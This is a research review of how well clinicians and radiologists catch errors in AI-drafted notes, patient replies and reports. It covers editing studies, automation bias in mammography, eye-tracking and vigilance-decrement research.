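Words that express certainty or doubt matter for gradual distortion because a diagnosis can go from "possible" to "likely" to certain without any new evidence. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched 62,811 pairs of draft and final sections for 536 such terms. Where clinicians reworded the draft, they made 3,440 sections more uncertain and 2,516 more certain. The most common change was from "likely" to "possibly".

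The lean towards doubt may be largely due to the length of the edits. Clinicians' replacement wording was over 40% longer than the original, and the list used for scoring contained 386 terms for doubt and only 46 for certainty, so longer text would tend to score as more uncertain. Both versions contained about three listed terms per 100 words. The evidence is firmer that clinicians adjust certainty in both directions, sometimes with a single word. Zhou and colleagues could not tell how many overconfident statements clinicians had read and accepted.

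### Differences between clinicians and over time

Cho and colleagues also sorted 207 of the Irvine clinicians into editing profiles. For each clinician, they measured the average change in the number of everyday health terms, such as "high blood pressure", and the share of note sections with no change. A clustering program grouped clinicians with similar figures into 175 moderate editors, 28 high-intensity editors, who probably restructured whole drafts, and four minimal editors, whose sections all showed no change.

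Cho and colleagues set the program to find three groups, so the number of groups is not a finding. The profiles also have little to do with catching errors. Correcting 50 mg to 500 mg doesn't change the count of everyday terms, and a clinician may delete half a note without removing anything false. The four minimal editors may have signed without reading, or they may have had good drafts. The profiles do show that a hospital's average can hide very different editing habits.

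Clinicians' habits could also change as they get used to a scribe. The closest thing to a study of this is *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,295 clinicians at a Swedish healthcare provider. Between clinicians' first two months of use and their later use, the median editing time went from 84.0 to 84.5 seconds, and the share of notes with no recorded edits went from 42.4% to 41.2%.

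Neither figure shifted as clinicians gained experience, which is weak evidence against a large decline in checking. The timer ran from a clinician's first change to the last, so it left out any reading before the first change, which a complacent clinician would be likely to skip. The medians also pool everyone's notes, so some clinicians may have edited less while others edited more. Sanmark and colleagues could not find out what happened to the unedited notes, which clinicians may have accepted, discarded or edited later in the patient's record. Some of the authors work for the scribe's maker, though the one who ran the statistical analysis does not.

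No published study appears to have followed the same clinicians for months and measured what share of the errors in their drafts they corrected. Researchers therefore don't know whether clinicians get better or worse with experience at catching scribe errors.

### Drafted replies to patients

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyses audit logs of how 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system handled AI-drafted replies to portal messages from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the model's instructions, particularly among physicians. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave clinicians more text to review for no benefit.

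A clinician may leave a draft unused because they saw a mistake, wanted a shorter reply or never read it, so an unused draft does not mean that they caught an error. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots nearly always needed to edit a draft before sending it.

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) tried to estimate how much editing AI replies to patients would need. They collected 146,000 patient messages, each paired with a clinician's written reply. They used about 144,000 of these pairs to train models and drew test sets of 100 to 300 messages from the rest. For each test message, an AI judge compared a model's draft with a clinician's reply and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete to turn the draft into the reply.

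The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with detailed instructions, wrote drafts in which about 20% of the text matched the clinician's reply. The drafts covered about 43% of what the clinician had written. Seegmiller and colleagues combined such figures into a single score and estimated that the best models would reduce clinicians' editing by 25% to 26% compared with writing from scratch.

The study offers a prediction, not a record of editing. The researchers' paper states that the hospital network does not allow their models to be used for live messages, although Dartmouth's news article about the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes the portal as using AI to draft replies.

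When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the estimated saving was 24%, about the same as for drafts from the best models. By this estimate, clinicians would rewrite most of a competent colleague's message, so heavy rewriting of an AI draft is poor evidence that the draft was wrong.

A reviewer could easily overlook one weakness in the drafts. Models without special training or instructions asked about symptoms in only 2% of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The AI reply suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician's reply asked whether she could be pregnant. The advice about diet is not obviously wrong, so a reviewer has to notice the missing question to improve the draft.

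### Why the amount of editing does not measure detection

The share of notes that doctors edit doesn't show how many errors they catch, because an unedited note may be correct and a heavily edited one may still contain its only serious error. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 drafts, ten of which contain a serious error. The first doctor corrects those ten and signs the other 90 unedited, missing none of the errors. The second doctor restyles 85 drafts and leaves 15% unedited, about the same share as the physicians at UC Davis, but removes only three of the errors, a miss rate of 70%.

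Edits can also add information that the software never had. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 patient encounters from a scribe in everyday use. They estimated that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one change that the software's inputs did not support. For instance, a doctor might add a recent lab result that nobody mentioned during the visit. Such an edit may improve the note without correcting a mistake in the draft, or it could introduce a mistake. The researchers have ties to Abridge, which makes scribes, but this finding does not obviously favor the product or its users.

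Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals monitor the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes for early signs that physicians have become less vigilant. A sudden change would be worth investigating, but hospitals could not tell its cause from these shares alone. If unedited notes rose from 15% to 40% after a software update, the drafts might have improved, or physicians might have stopped reading them.

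Editing records can't show whether a clinician read the text before signing. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 health professionals at a Romanian hospital and its affiliated university about this. The 56 who used generative AI for documentation at least weekly said they checked, on average, only 70.3% of its outputs line by line, even though 64.3% of them had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care.

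Users who put more trust in AI's accuracy tended to check a smaller share of its output (a modest correlation of −0.31). It is unclear from the survey whether trust led to less checking. Most users worked with ChatGPT rather than an ambient scribe, so the exact share may not apply to scribe notes. People may also overstate how carefully they check, in which case the true share was lower.

To measure detection, researchers would need the recording, the AI draft and the signed note from the same visit. Independent reviewers would use the recording to list the errors in the draft, then look for each one in the signed note. They would also have to count any errors the clinician introduced, and check the patient's record before marking added information as false.

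Existing studies have used parts of this method. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, an Australian study, drew on transcripts, AI notes and final record entries, but used them to model how much time the scribe saved. The University of Washington describes a study in which 30 raters scored notes for quality without knowing whether a human or an AI scribe had written them. The human notes scored higher in every case. Similar blinded scoring could compare drafts with their signed versions. One practical obstacle is that the audio may not be stored. The Swedish scribe processed audio as it arrived and did not keep it.

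### Why omissions are hard to see

Omissions were the most common error in the UC Davis drafts. In one draft, the physical examination section didn't say which ear the findings concerned. Omissions also made up 88 of the 127 errors in Biro's scripted visits. Biro's team points out that clinicians have to recall the visit to find an omission, whereas a wrong statement is on the page for them to recognise.

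Reading more carefully helps less with omissions than with other errors. A doctor can check every dose in the note, but has no list of symptoms to check the note against unless they wrote one during the visit or go back to the transcript. A shorter note may even look better, since clinicians spend much of their editing time cutting text.

Clinicians restore some missing content. In the Irvine interviews, several described adding symptoms the patient had denied, which help rule out other diagnoses. The clinicians had asked about these symptoms themselves, which probably made the omissions easier to notice. A remark the patient made in passing may be easier to forget. Many omissions also do little harm. At UC Davis, physicians gave 28 of the 64 omissions a severity of 1 and only seven a severity of 4 or 5.

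Sometimes the clinician never had the information that is missing from the draft note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note, and another carried 12. Omissions got through more often than other errors, with one scribe carrying over six of the nine and the other seven. In one scripted omission, the interpreter left out a patient's remark about not hearing well. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language wouldn't know about that complaint, so a draft that also omits it would match the doctor's memory of the visit.

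### What happens to an error after signing

After a clinician signs a note, other people and software use it as a source. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026), a letter in *JMIR Medical Informatics*, describes several ways an error can spread. Another clinician may copy it into a later note or summarise it in a referral. Billing codes, orders and disease registries may rely on it, and an AI system may include it in a summary of the patient's history. A wrong dose can reappear in the next medication list. If the note leaves out the reason for a plan, a later clinician may follow the plan without knowing why.

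Copying can make an error look well supported. A doctor who finds the same wrong dose in a visit note, a medication list and a referral letter may think three sources confirm it, even though all three were copied from one draft.

An omission may last longer than a false statement. If a note wrongly lists diabetes, a normal blood sugar result may eventually make someone doubt it. But if a note leaves out a patient's breathlessness, no later finding will contradict the note. The next clinician may not know the patient ever mentioned the symptom, and an AI summary built from the notes will leave it out too.

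Clinicians were copying errors between electronic notes long before AI scribes, and scribes may reduce this copying. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, compared notes from 14 US emergency departments. They found text copied forward from earlier notes in 9.4% of AI-assisted notes and 18.3% of conventional ones. A scribe drafts from the current conversation, so the clinician has less reason to paste in old text. But clinicians chose when to use the scribe, and they may have chosen visits where they would have copied less anyway. The comparison also covers only text copied into AI-assisted notes, not how often clinicians or software later reused errors from them.

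Sorin and Klang make an argument about these risks but do not measure them. They call for studies that track errors from the visit through the AI draft and the signed note into later notes, referrals, orders and AI summaries. These studies could also test for gradual distortion if researchers compared each document with the original recording.

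## How do AI suggestions and draft reports anchor radiologists?

Radiologists often adopt a wrong AI suggestion even while looking at the image that contradicts it. Experiments with mammograms (breast X-rays) have measured how strongly AI output influences findings, meaning what radiologists think the image shows. Researchers know much less about whether the wording of an AI draft similarly influences the final report.

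Mammograms suit such experiments better than scribe notes. Each reading ends in a rating or a yes-or-no decision about further tests, both of which are easy to score. A biopsy or a few years of follow-up shows whether the woman had cancer.

### Wrong suggestions after a run of correct ones

Sánchez considers *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) the clearest estimate of automation bias. In this experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The product did not exist, and the researchers supplied the suggestions themselves, so they could decide when the "AI" would be wrong.

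The radiologists put each mammogram into a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides follow-up. Category 2 means a benign finding, 3 usually leads to an early repeat scan, and 4 usually leads to a biopsy. So an error of one category can change whether a woman has a biopsy.

The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. With a correct suggestion, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. With a wrong one, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, and Dratsch was surprised that the suggestions misled them too.

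Experience helped most clearly when the suggested category was too high. In those cases, Dratsch and colleagues measured an average bias score of 4.0 among inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 among the moderately experienced and 1.2 among the very experienced.

The 60-point fall among inexperienced radiologists overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have done alone. If they would have scored 60% unaided, correct suggestions raised their score by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. All 27 radiologists also saw the ten correct suggestions first, so it's unclear how much that opening run contributed. And a hospital would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

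### What eye tracking adds

A radiologist can miss a cancer because their gaze never lands on it, or because they look at it and decide it is harmless. The report reads the same in both cases. An eye tracker, a camera that follows the eyes using infrared light, can help tell them apart. It records each fixation, which is a pause of the gaze on one spot.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with Lunit's commercial AI system, which marks suspicious regions and scores each out of 100. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 women without cancer whose images it had marked.

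On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI (about ten cancers) and 39% with it (five or six). The AI's error was to leave these cancers unmarked, and readers apparently took the absence of a mark as reassurance. This resembles an omission in a scribe's note, except that the readers still had all the evidence in front of them.

False marks did less harm. On the 14 cases without cancer, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers recalled fewer healthy women when the AI had wrongly marked something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the system put three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers flagged something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them more than the marks worried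 them.

Everyone read without AI first, so a change in the readers' standards between the two rounds could explain part of these results. A reader who becomes more reluctant to recall anyone will miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, which is the pattern Taib and colleagues found.

The changes in gaze were small. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. On the false alarms, their fixations lasted 0.54 seconds on average with AI and 0.56 without. (AuntMinnie's account attaches the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the researchers' own abstract reports them for the false alarms.)

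In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib's team attributes the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". That may be right, but readers made only about one fewer fixation in a 30-second reading, while the number of cancers they found fell by nearly half. The explanation works only if the lost fixations would often have landed on the cancer, and a fixation rate for the whole case can't show whether they would have. Readers may well have looked at some of these cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

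In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the gaze of twelve radiologists as they read mammograms with and without a different commercial AI system. The mammograms came from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists spent 5.4 seconds looking at the region of the cancer, up from 4.4, and looked directly at 9.5% of the breast's area, down from 11.1%.

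This time AI support improved the readings. Accuracy, measured as the chance that a radiologist would rate a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, though neither change was statistically significant.

The two studies are compatible because in both, the AI changed where or how often radiologists looked, and whether that helped depended on whether the AI was right. Gommers and colleagues didn't select cases for the AI's failures, and their system outperformed the radiologists using it, as the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe pointed out in an editorial described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Gommers suggests, in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, that low scores reassured radiologists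 and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. That reassurance would be dangerous if a cancer received a low score.

A rough calculation shows how a system can help on average and still do serious harm. Suppose AI support raises detection by 8 percentage points for cancers it marks, and lowers it by 32 points, as in Taib's study, for cancers it doesn't. If the AI fails to mark a share *q* of cancers, the net change in sensitivity is

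8(1 − *q*) − 32*q* percentage points,

which is positive as long as *q* is below 20%. A hospital with a good system would see better results overall. But if someone altered the system to stop marking one uncommon type of cancer, radiologists would probably find fewer cancers of that type than they would have found alone, and the average might barely move. An ordinary software change could have the same effect. In Hall's article, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that people who are used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after an update.

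### Small errors and heatmaps

A 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan used the wrong suggestions that most resemble a single step in a gradual distortion. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the team shifted 30% of an AI system's suggestions for 200 mammograms by one category, making them wrong but still plausible. Six breast radiologists, who did not know about the changes, read the mammograms in three rounds at least a month apart. They worked alone in the first round, with the AI's suggestions in the second, and in the third with both the suggestions and a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most influenced the AI.

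For half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion before deciding, and in the second round they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). For the other half, they rated the case before seeing the suggestion, and in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%) they then changed a correct rating to the AI's wrong one.

The second figure is better evidence that the AI caused the error, because radiologists who changed a correct rating had already found the right answer. Those who saw the suggestion first might have chosen the same wrong category without it. The two rates are close, which raises doubts about how much protection an initial unaided reading would give by itself.

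Pesapane's team calls the second effect "anchoring-related revision bias", which is a confusing name. An anchor is usually whatever comes first, which here was the radiologist's own correct rating, so a stronger anchor would have prevented the mistake. Deferring to a machine after reaching the right answer is automation bias. The 36.1% figure, for suggestions that came first, probably includes both biases, because a radiologist could have started from the AI's category and stayed near it, or formed a different view and then deferred to the AI.

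With heatmaps, radiologists followed wrong suggestions in 17.8% of readings when the AI came first and 17.2% when it came second, about half the earlier rates. The heatmaps thus made errors less persuasive, despite the warning in the article's headline that AI can make an error "more persuasive". The idea that an explanation can backfire comes from an opinion piece, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, in which Pesapane warns that a heatmap "can make an incorrect assessment feel more convincing". That is plausible, but the experiment did not find this effect overall.

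The benefit of heatmaps may be smaller than it looks, because the heatmap round always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same 200 mammograms for the third time. In the raw counts, the odds of following a wrong suggestion were about 62% lower with heatmaps when the AI came first. After the team adjusted for other influences, the reduction was 44%.

The way the researchers created the errors may also have favoured the heatmaps. They changed the suggested category, but the heatmaps presumably still came from the original analysis, so a radiologist could have noticed that the coloured area did not fit the suggestion. When a model makes its own mistake, the same faulty analysis produces both the suggestion and the heatmap, so the two may agree.

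Other evidence is less favourable to explanations. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study of systematically biased AI in which explanations raised clinicians' accuracy only from 61.7% to 63.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The mock AI in Dratsch's experiment had a heatmap display, but radiologists still followed many of its wrong suggestions. Written explanations could be more persuasive than heatmaps because they give reasons. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a South Korean study in which ten readers used language models on 100 chest cases. The researchers think expertise may protect readers against "persuasive but incorrect rationales".

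Experience also gave only partial protection in Pesapane's study. Before seeing heatmaps, the least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong suggestions shown first, and the most experienced followed 30.0%. Each group had only two people, so the size of the gap is unreliable, but its direction agrees with Dratsch's larger experiment.

### When the AI drafts the report

In the mammography experiments, the AI offered a mark or a category. A draft report gives radiologists a whole set of findings in finished sentences, and each finding stays in the report unless they change it.

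In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) ran a small pilot to see what radiologists do with flawed drafts. One qualified radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CT scans, sometimes starting from a standard template for a normal scan and sometimes from a draft. GPT-4 wrote the simulated drafts from the original radiologists' reports, then added one to three errors, such as false findings or omissions, to half of them.

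Median reporting time fell 24%, from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the drafts. An experienced radiologist then checked the signed reports and found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report in the 30 that began as drafts and 0.38 in the 29 others. Those averages amount to about eight and 11 errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The result is mildly encouraging. The readers edited roughly 15 drafts containing at least 15 planted errors, yet only about eight significant errors of any origin remained in the 30 reports. Either the readers removed many of the planted errors or the checker considered many of them minor. Acosta and colleagues didn't count how many planted errors survived, so the pilot doesn't provide a miss rate.

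The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was true, so an invented nodule would have stood out, but an omitted one would have left an unmarked sentence saying that the lungs were clear. The time saving was uneven. One reader's mean time rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds, although that reader's median fell slightly. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a radiology AI company that one of them co-founded.

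In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of eight trainee radiologists and medical students in Aachen, Germany, as they reported on 35 chest X-rays. The participants reported in three ways: in their own words, on a blank template that listed the findings to grade, and on the same template with the AI's grades already filled in.

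The filled-in template made the reports more accurate. Agreement with a panel of experts, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.58 for free text, 0.60 for the blank template and 0.71 for the filled-in one. The AI alone scored 0.81, so the readers made its answers worse overall by replacing some correct grades with wrong ones. Radiologists can evidently give an AI draft too little weight as well as too much. These readers knew that the AI was a work in progress, and six of the eight said they had little trust in it.

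The four novices looked at each X-ray for 28.4 seconds when writing free text, 16.5 with the blank template and 8.8 with the template filled in with the AI's grades. The four more experienced readers hardly changed, with times of 8.1, 6.1 and 6.5 seconds. The difference between the blank and filled-in templates was not statistically significant, so these times don't establish that the AI's answers made novices look less. The template itself probably explains much of the drop. Everyone also used the three formats in the same order on the same X-rays, so familiarity with the images may have shortened the later viewing times.

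Both templates drew the readers' eyes towards the areas they covered, and the readers paid less attention to places such as the tops of the lungs. A draft could do something similar, since a reader who checks each sentence against the image may not look at areas the draft doesn't mention. Khoobi and colleagues planted no errors, so they could not test whether this leads to missed findings.

### Larger studies of draft reports

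Huang and colleagues ran the largest published comparison in live practice, using their drafting system for plain X-rays, described earlier. Radiologists completed 11,980 reports with AI drafts in an average of 160 seconds each, compared with 189 seconds for a matched set from before they used the system. Other radiologists graded 400 reports of each kind without knowing which had begun as AI drafts, and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or the number of omissions. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones.

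Newer studies also report time savings. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (2025) describes a follow-up by the same group with 52,230 CT scans. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported that AI help cut their average time per CT scan from about 26 minutes to 13, but the study did not test accuracy. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* found that junior radiologists who edited AI drafts wrote slightly better reports than those who worked without them, with average scores of 4.36 and 4.12. A senior radiologist revised and finalised every report in both groups.

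These results do not show that radiologists resist anchoring, because the comparisons pool sound and flawed drafts. If most drafts are sound, their benefits can hide the harm from the flawed ones. To measure anchoring, researchers would have to look only at cases where the draft was flawed and compare the final reports with reports radiologists wrote for the same images without seeing the draft.

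*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds et al., 2025) shows how large the hidden harm could be. Nine radiologists graded reports on 561 chest X-ray examinations without knowing whether a colleague or the AI had written them. They found critical errors in 4.6% of the AI's reports and 3.0% of the colleagues', and at least one omission in 12.7% of the AI's and 8.0% of the colleagues'.

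Nobody edited the AI reports in that study. Suppose radiologists used them as drafts, added no new critical errors, and missed two thirds of the existing ones, as physicians did with flawed replies in Biro's simulation. About 3.1% of the final reports would contain a critical error, almost the same rate as when radiologists write from scratch. A hospital would see faster reporting and no loss of accuracy, even though its radiologists were missing most of the critical errors in the drafts.

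A hospital that tracks only its overall accuracy would not know how few errors in the AI drafts its radiologists were catching. This would matter a great deal if the drafts stopped being good.

### Anchoring on findings and on wording

The earlier example showed anchoring on a finding, where a draft's "6 mm" lowered a radiologist's measurement of a nodule from 9 mm to 7 mm. Radiologists can also anchor on a draft's wording. Suppose the same draft calls the nodule "likely benign" and recommends another scan in 12 months. A radiologist might correct the size but keep both phrases, even though they would not have written them if they had started from a blank page.

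The evidence that AI-suggested findings anchor readers is fairly strong. Dratsch, Taib and Pesapane tested 43 readers in total, and in all three experiments readings were worse when the AI output was wrong. The exact rates depend on the artificial mix of cases in each experiment. All three studies used mammograms, so it is unclear how well the results apply to a CT scan with dozens of possible findings.

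Evidence on whether a draft's wording anchors radiologists is thin and indirect. No published experiment appears to have given radiologists drafts with the same findings in different words and compared their final reports. Researchers have instead measured how much of a draft radiologists keep. In Huang's study, radiologists made 31 word changes per 100 words of the draft for the median chest X-ray, and 63 for other X-rays.

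Low editing is poor evidence of anchoring in that study. The model had learned from the same hospital system's reports and received the name of the radiologist who would read the image, so it may have written roughly what that radiologist would have written anyway. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes an experiment in which the share of drafts approved without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2% as five radiologists worked through 756 chest X-rays. That share is as hard to interpret as the share of clinic notes that doctors leave unedited.

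Two studies of trainees address the question more directly, because they separate what the reader saw from what the reader concluded. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents assessed breast images alongside wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the recommended management to fit the wrong estimate. They chose the wrong category but recommended the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

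The other study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked residents why they changed their assessments after seeing AI output. Their reasons for changing the category varied and included the AI pointing out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Written reports express confidence in words such as "probably" and "definite", so AI could plausibly shift those words without changing the finding. But the residents in both studies were responding to AI assessments, not editing AI-written sentences.

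Radiologists can also anchor on human-written reports. *Why we still miss breast cancers* attributes some missed cancers to overreliance on earlier reports. In its example, a radiologist judged a 43-year-old woman's calcium deposits benign in 2015. In 2020, a different radiologist reported that the deposits had slowly increased in number and had a suspicious shape. A biopsy found an early form of breast cancer, and she chose to have the breast removed. A single case can't show that the first report delayed the diagnosis, but it shows how a "benign" label can stay in a patient's record while the image changes.

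In the invented nodule example, the software changed only the recommended interval, in letters and summaries that clinicians checked without the image. It never misread a scan, so the mammography experiments are weak evidence about this kind of distortion. A more direct test would give two groups of radiologists the same scan and the same draft report, except that one draft would recommend a repeat scan in three months and the other in six. If the groups' final recommendations differed, the interval in the draft would be the cause.

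## Does attention fade over a session, or when the AI is usually right?

Experts don't necessarily get worse at checking cases as a session goes on. In English breast screening, researchers found no significant drop in the share of cancers specialists caught as they read up to 200 women's mammograms in a row. People tend to miss more when what they are looking for is rare, and when they must monitor a steadily running machine while doing other work. Clinicians who check AI drafts often work under both conditions, but most of the evidence comes from mammograms and simulated cockpits.

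Fatigue is easy to confuse with the vigilance decrement and complacency. Fatigue builds up over a long shift or a night without sleep, whereas the vigilance decrement usually appears within an hour of continuous monitoring. Shorter shifts might reduce fatigue but would do little about complacency, which could affect even a rested doctor reading the first draft of the day.

### Radar operators and the vigilance decrement

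During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) note that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging the observers to be especially alert had no effect. Hospitals that rely on reminding clinicians to stay alert may therefore find that it doesn't help.

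A fall in detection can have two causes. The observer may have become worse at telling a signal from background noise, or may still see the difference but want stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Psychologists separate the two by counting false alarms as well as hits. They measure discrimination as *d*′ and the threshold for raising an alarm as *c*:

*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

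*c* = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d*′ means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means more reluctance to raise an alarm. (Psychologists often call *d*′ "sensitivity", but it is not the same as the share of true problems flagged, which also depends on the threshold.)

In this invented example, a clinician reviews 100 faulty drafts and 100 sound ones early in a session, and the same numbers later:

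| | Faulty drafts flagged (hits) | Sound drafts flagged (false alarms) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 80 | 10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later, with a stricter threshold | 60 | 3 | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Later, with worse discrimination | 60 | 24 | 0.96 | 0.23 |

The clinician misses 40 faulty drafts in both of the later cases. When the cause is a stricter threshold, the clinician also raises fewer false alarms and could recover the lost hits by flagging drafts more readily. Doing so when discrimination has worsened would produce even more false alarms.

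Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether the decline in detection comes more from poorer discrimination or from a stricter threshold for responding. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that discrimination usually declined, but Klein and Feltmate note that newer work has challenged this conclusion. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that many standard tasks produce too few false alarms to measure discrimination reliably. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites an argument that much of the decline comes from people adopting a stricter threshold as their motivation and effort change.

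Mackworth's signals vanished after a moment, while an AI draft stays on the screen, and that difference probably matters more for clinicians. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals stay in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* also contrasts Mackworth's brief signals with medical images, which stay on the screen until the expert moves on.

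### A trial with 1.2 million women

In England, two readers (radiologists or other specialists qualified to interpret mammograms) examine each woman's images. They usually work through each batch in the same order, so if both become less vigilant towards the end, they will be least vigilant when examining the same women's images. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, proposed reversing the order for one reader so that this would happen on different women's images.

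The CO-OPS trial tested this idea at 46 screening centres. Software randomly assigned 37,724 batches, with a median of 35 women each, to have the second reading in the same order as the first or in the opposite order. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis et al., 2016) reports that readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The team had designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 points. That is above the interval, so a benefit of that size is unlikely.

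Readers also disagreed about as often when they read in opposite orders (3.43% of women) as when they read in the same order (3.48%). If vigilance faded over a session, opposite orders should have produced more disagreement, because a fresh reader would flag some cancers that a less vigilant one had missed. At most centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden some disagreements. But at the 16 centres that concealed it, cancer detection was just as similar between the two orders.

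A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial might have missed a decline that starts later. But many readers went straight from one batch to the next. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the time stamps on readers' decisions to reconstruct these longer sessions. They counted how many women's mammograms each reader had examined since the last break of at least 20 minutes, up to 200.

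Readers became faster and recalled fewer women for further tests. The average time per woman fell from 73.7 seconds at the start to 60.6 by the 100th woman and 55.1 by the 200th. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.69% and then 3.24%. Sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, did not change significantly, so readers mostly spared healthy women unnecessary tests. In a programme that screens two million women a year, recalling 3.24% of them instead of 4.66% would mean 28,400 fewer recalls.

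These data don't rule out a modest decline in detection. The odds that a reader detected a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional women (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that compounds to 0.998⁴⁰, or about 0.92 (0.79 to 1.03), so the odds could have fallen by as much as a fifth or not at all.

Readers seem to have gradually raised their threshold for recalling women, with no matching change in *d*′. They may have missed few additional cancers because English readers start by recalling women with minimal signs of disease, so the cases they stopped recalling were mostly harmless. When two readers read the same batch in opposite orders, both recalled fewer women as they went along, so the drop was not simply due to easier cases coming later.

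Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women that did find a small drop in cancer detection. Over the first 100 cases, readers detected 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women (a relative fall of 5%) and raised 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000 (19%). Norwegian readers spent less time on each case, so working even faster may have reduced their detection more.

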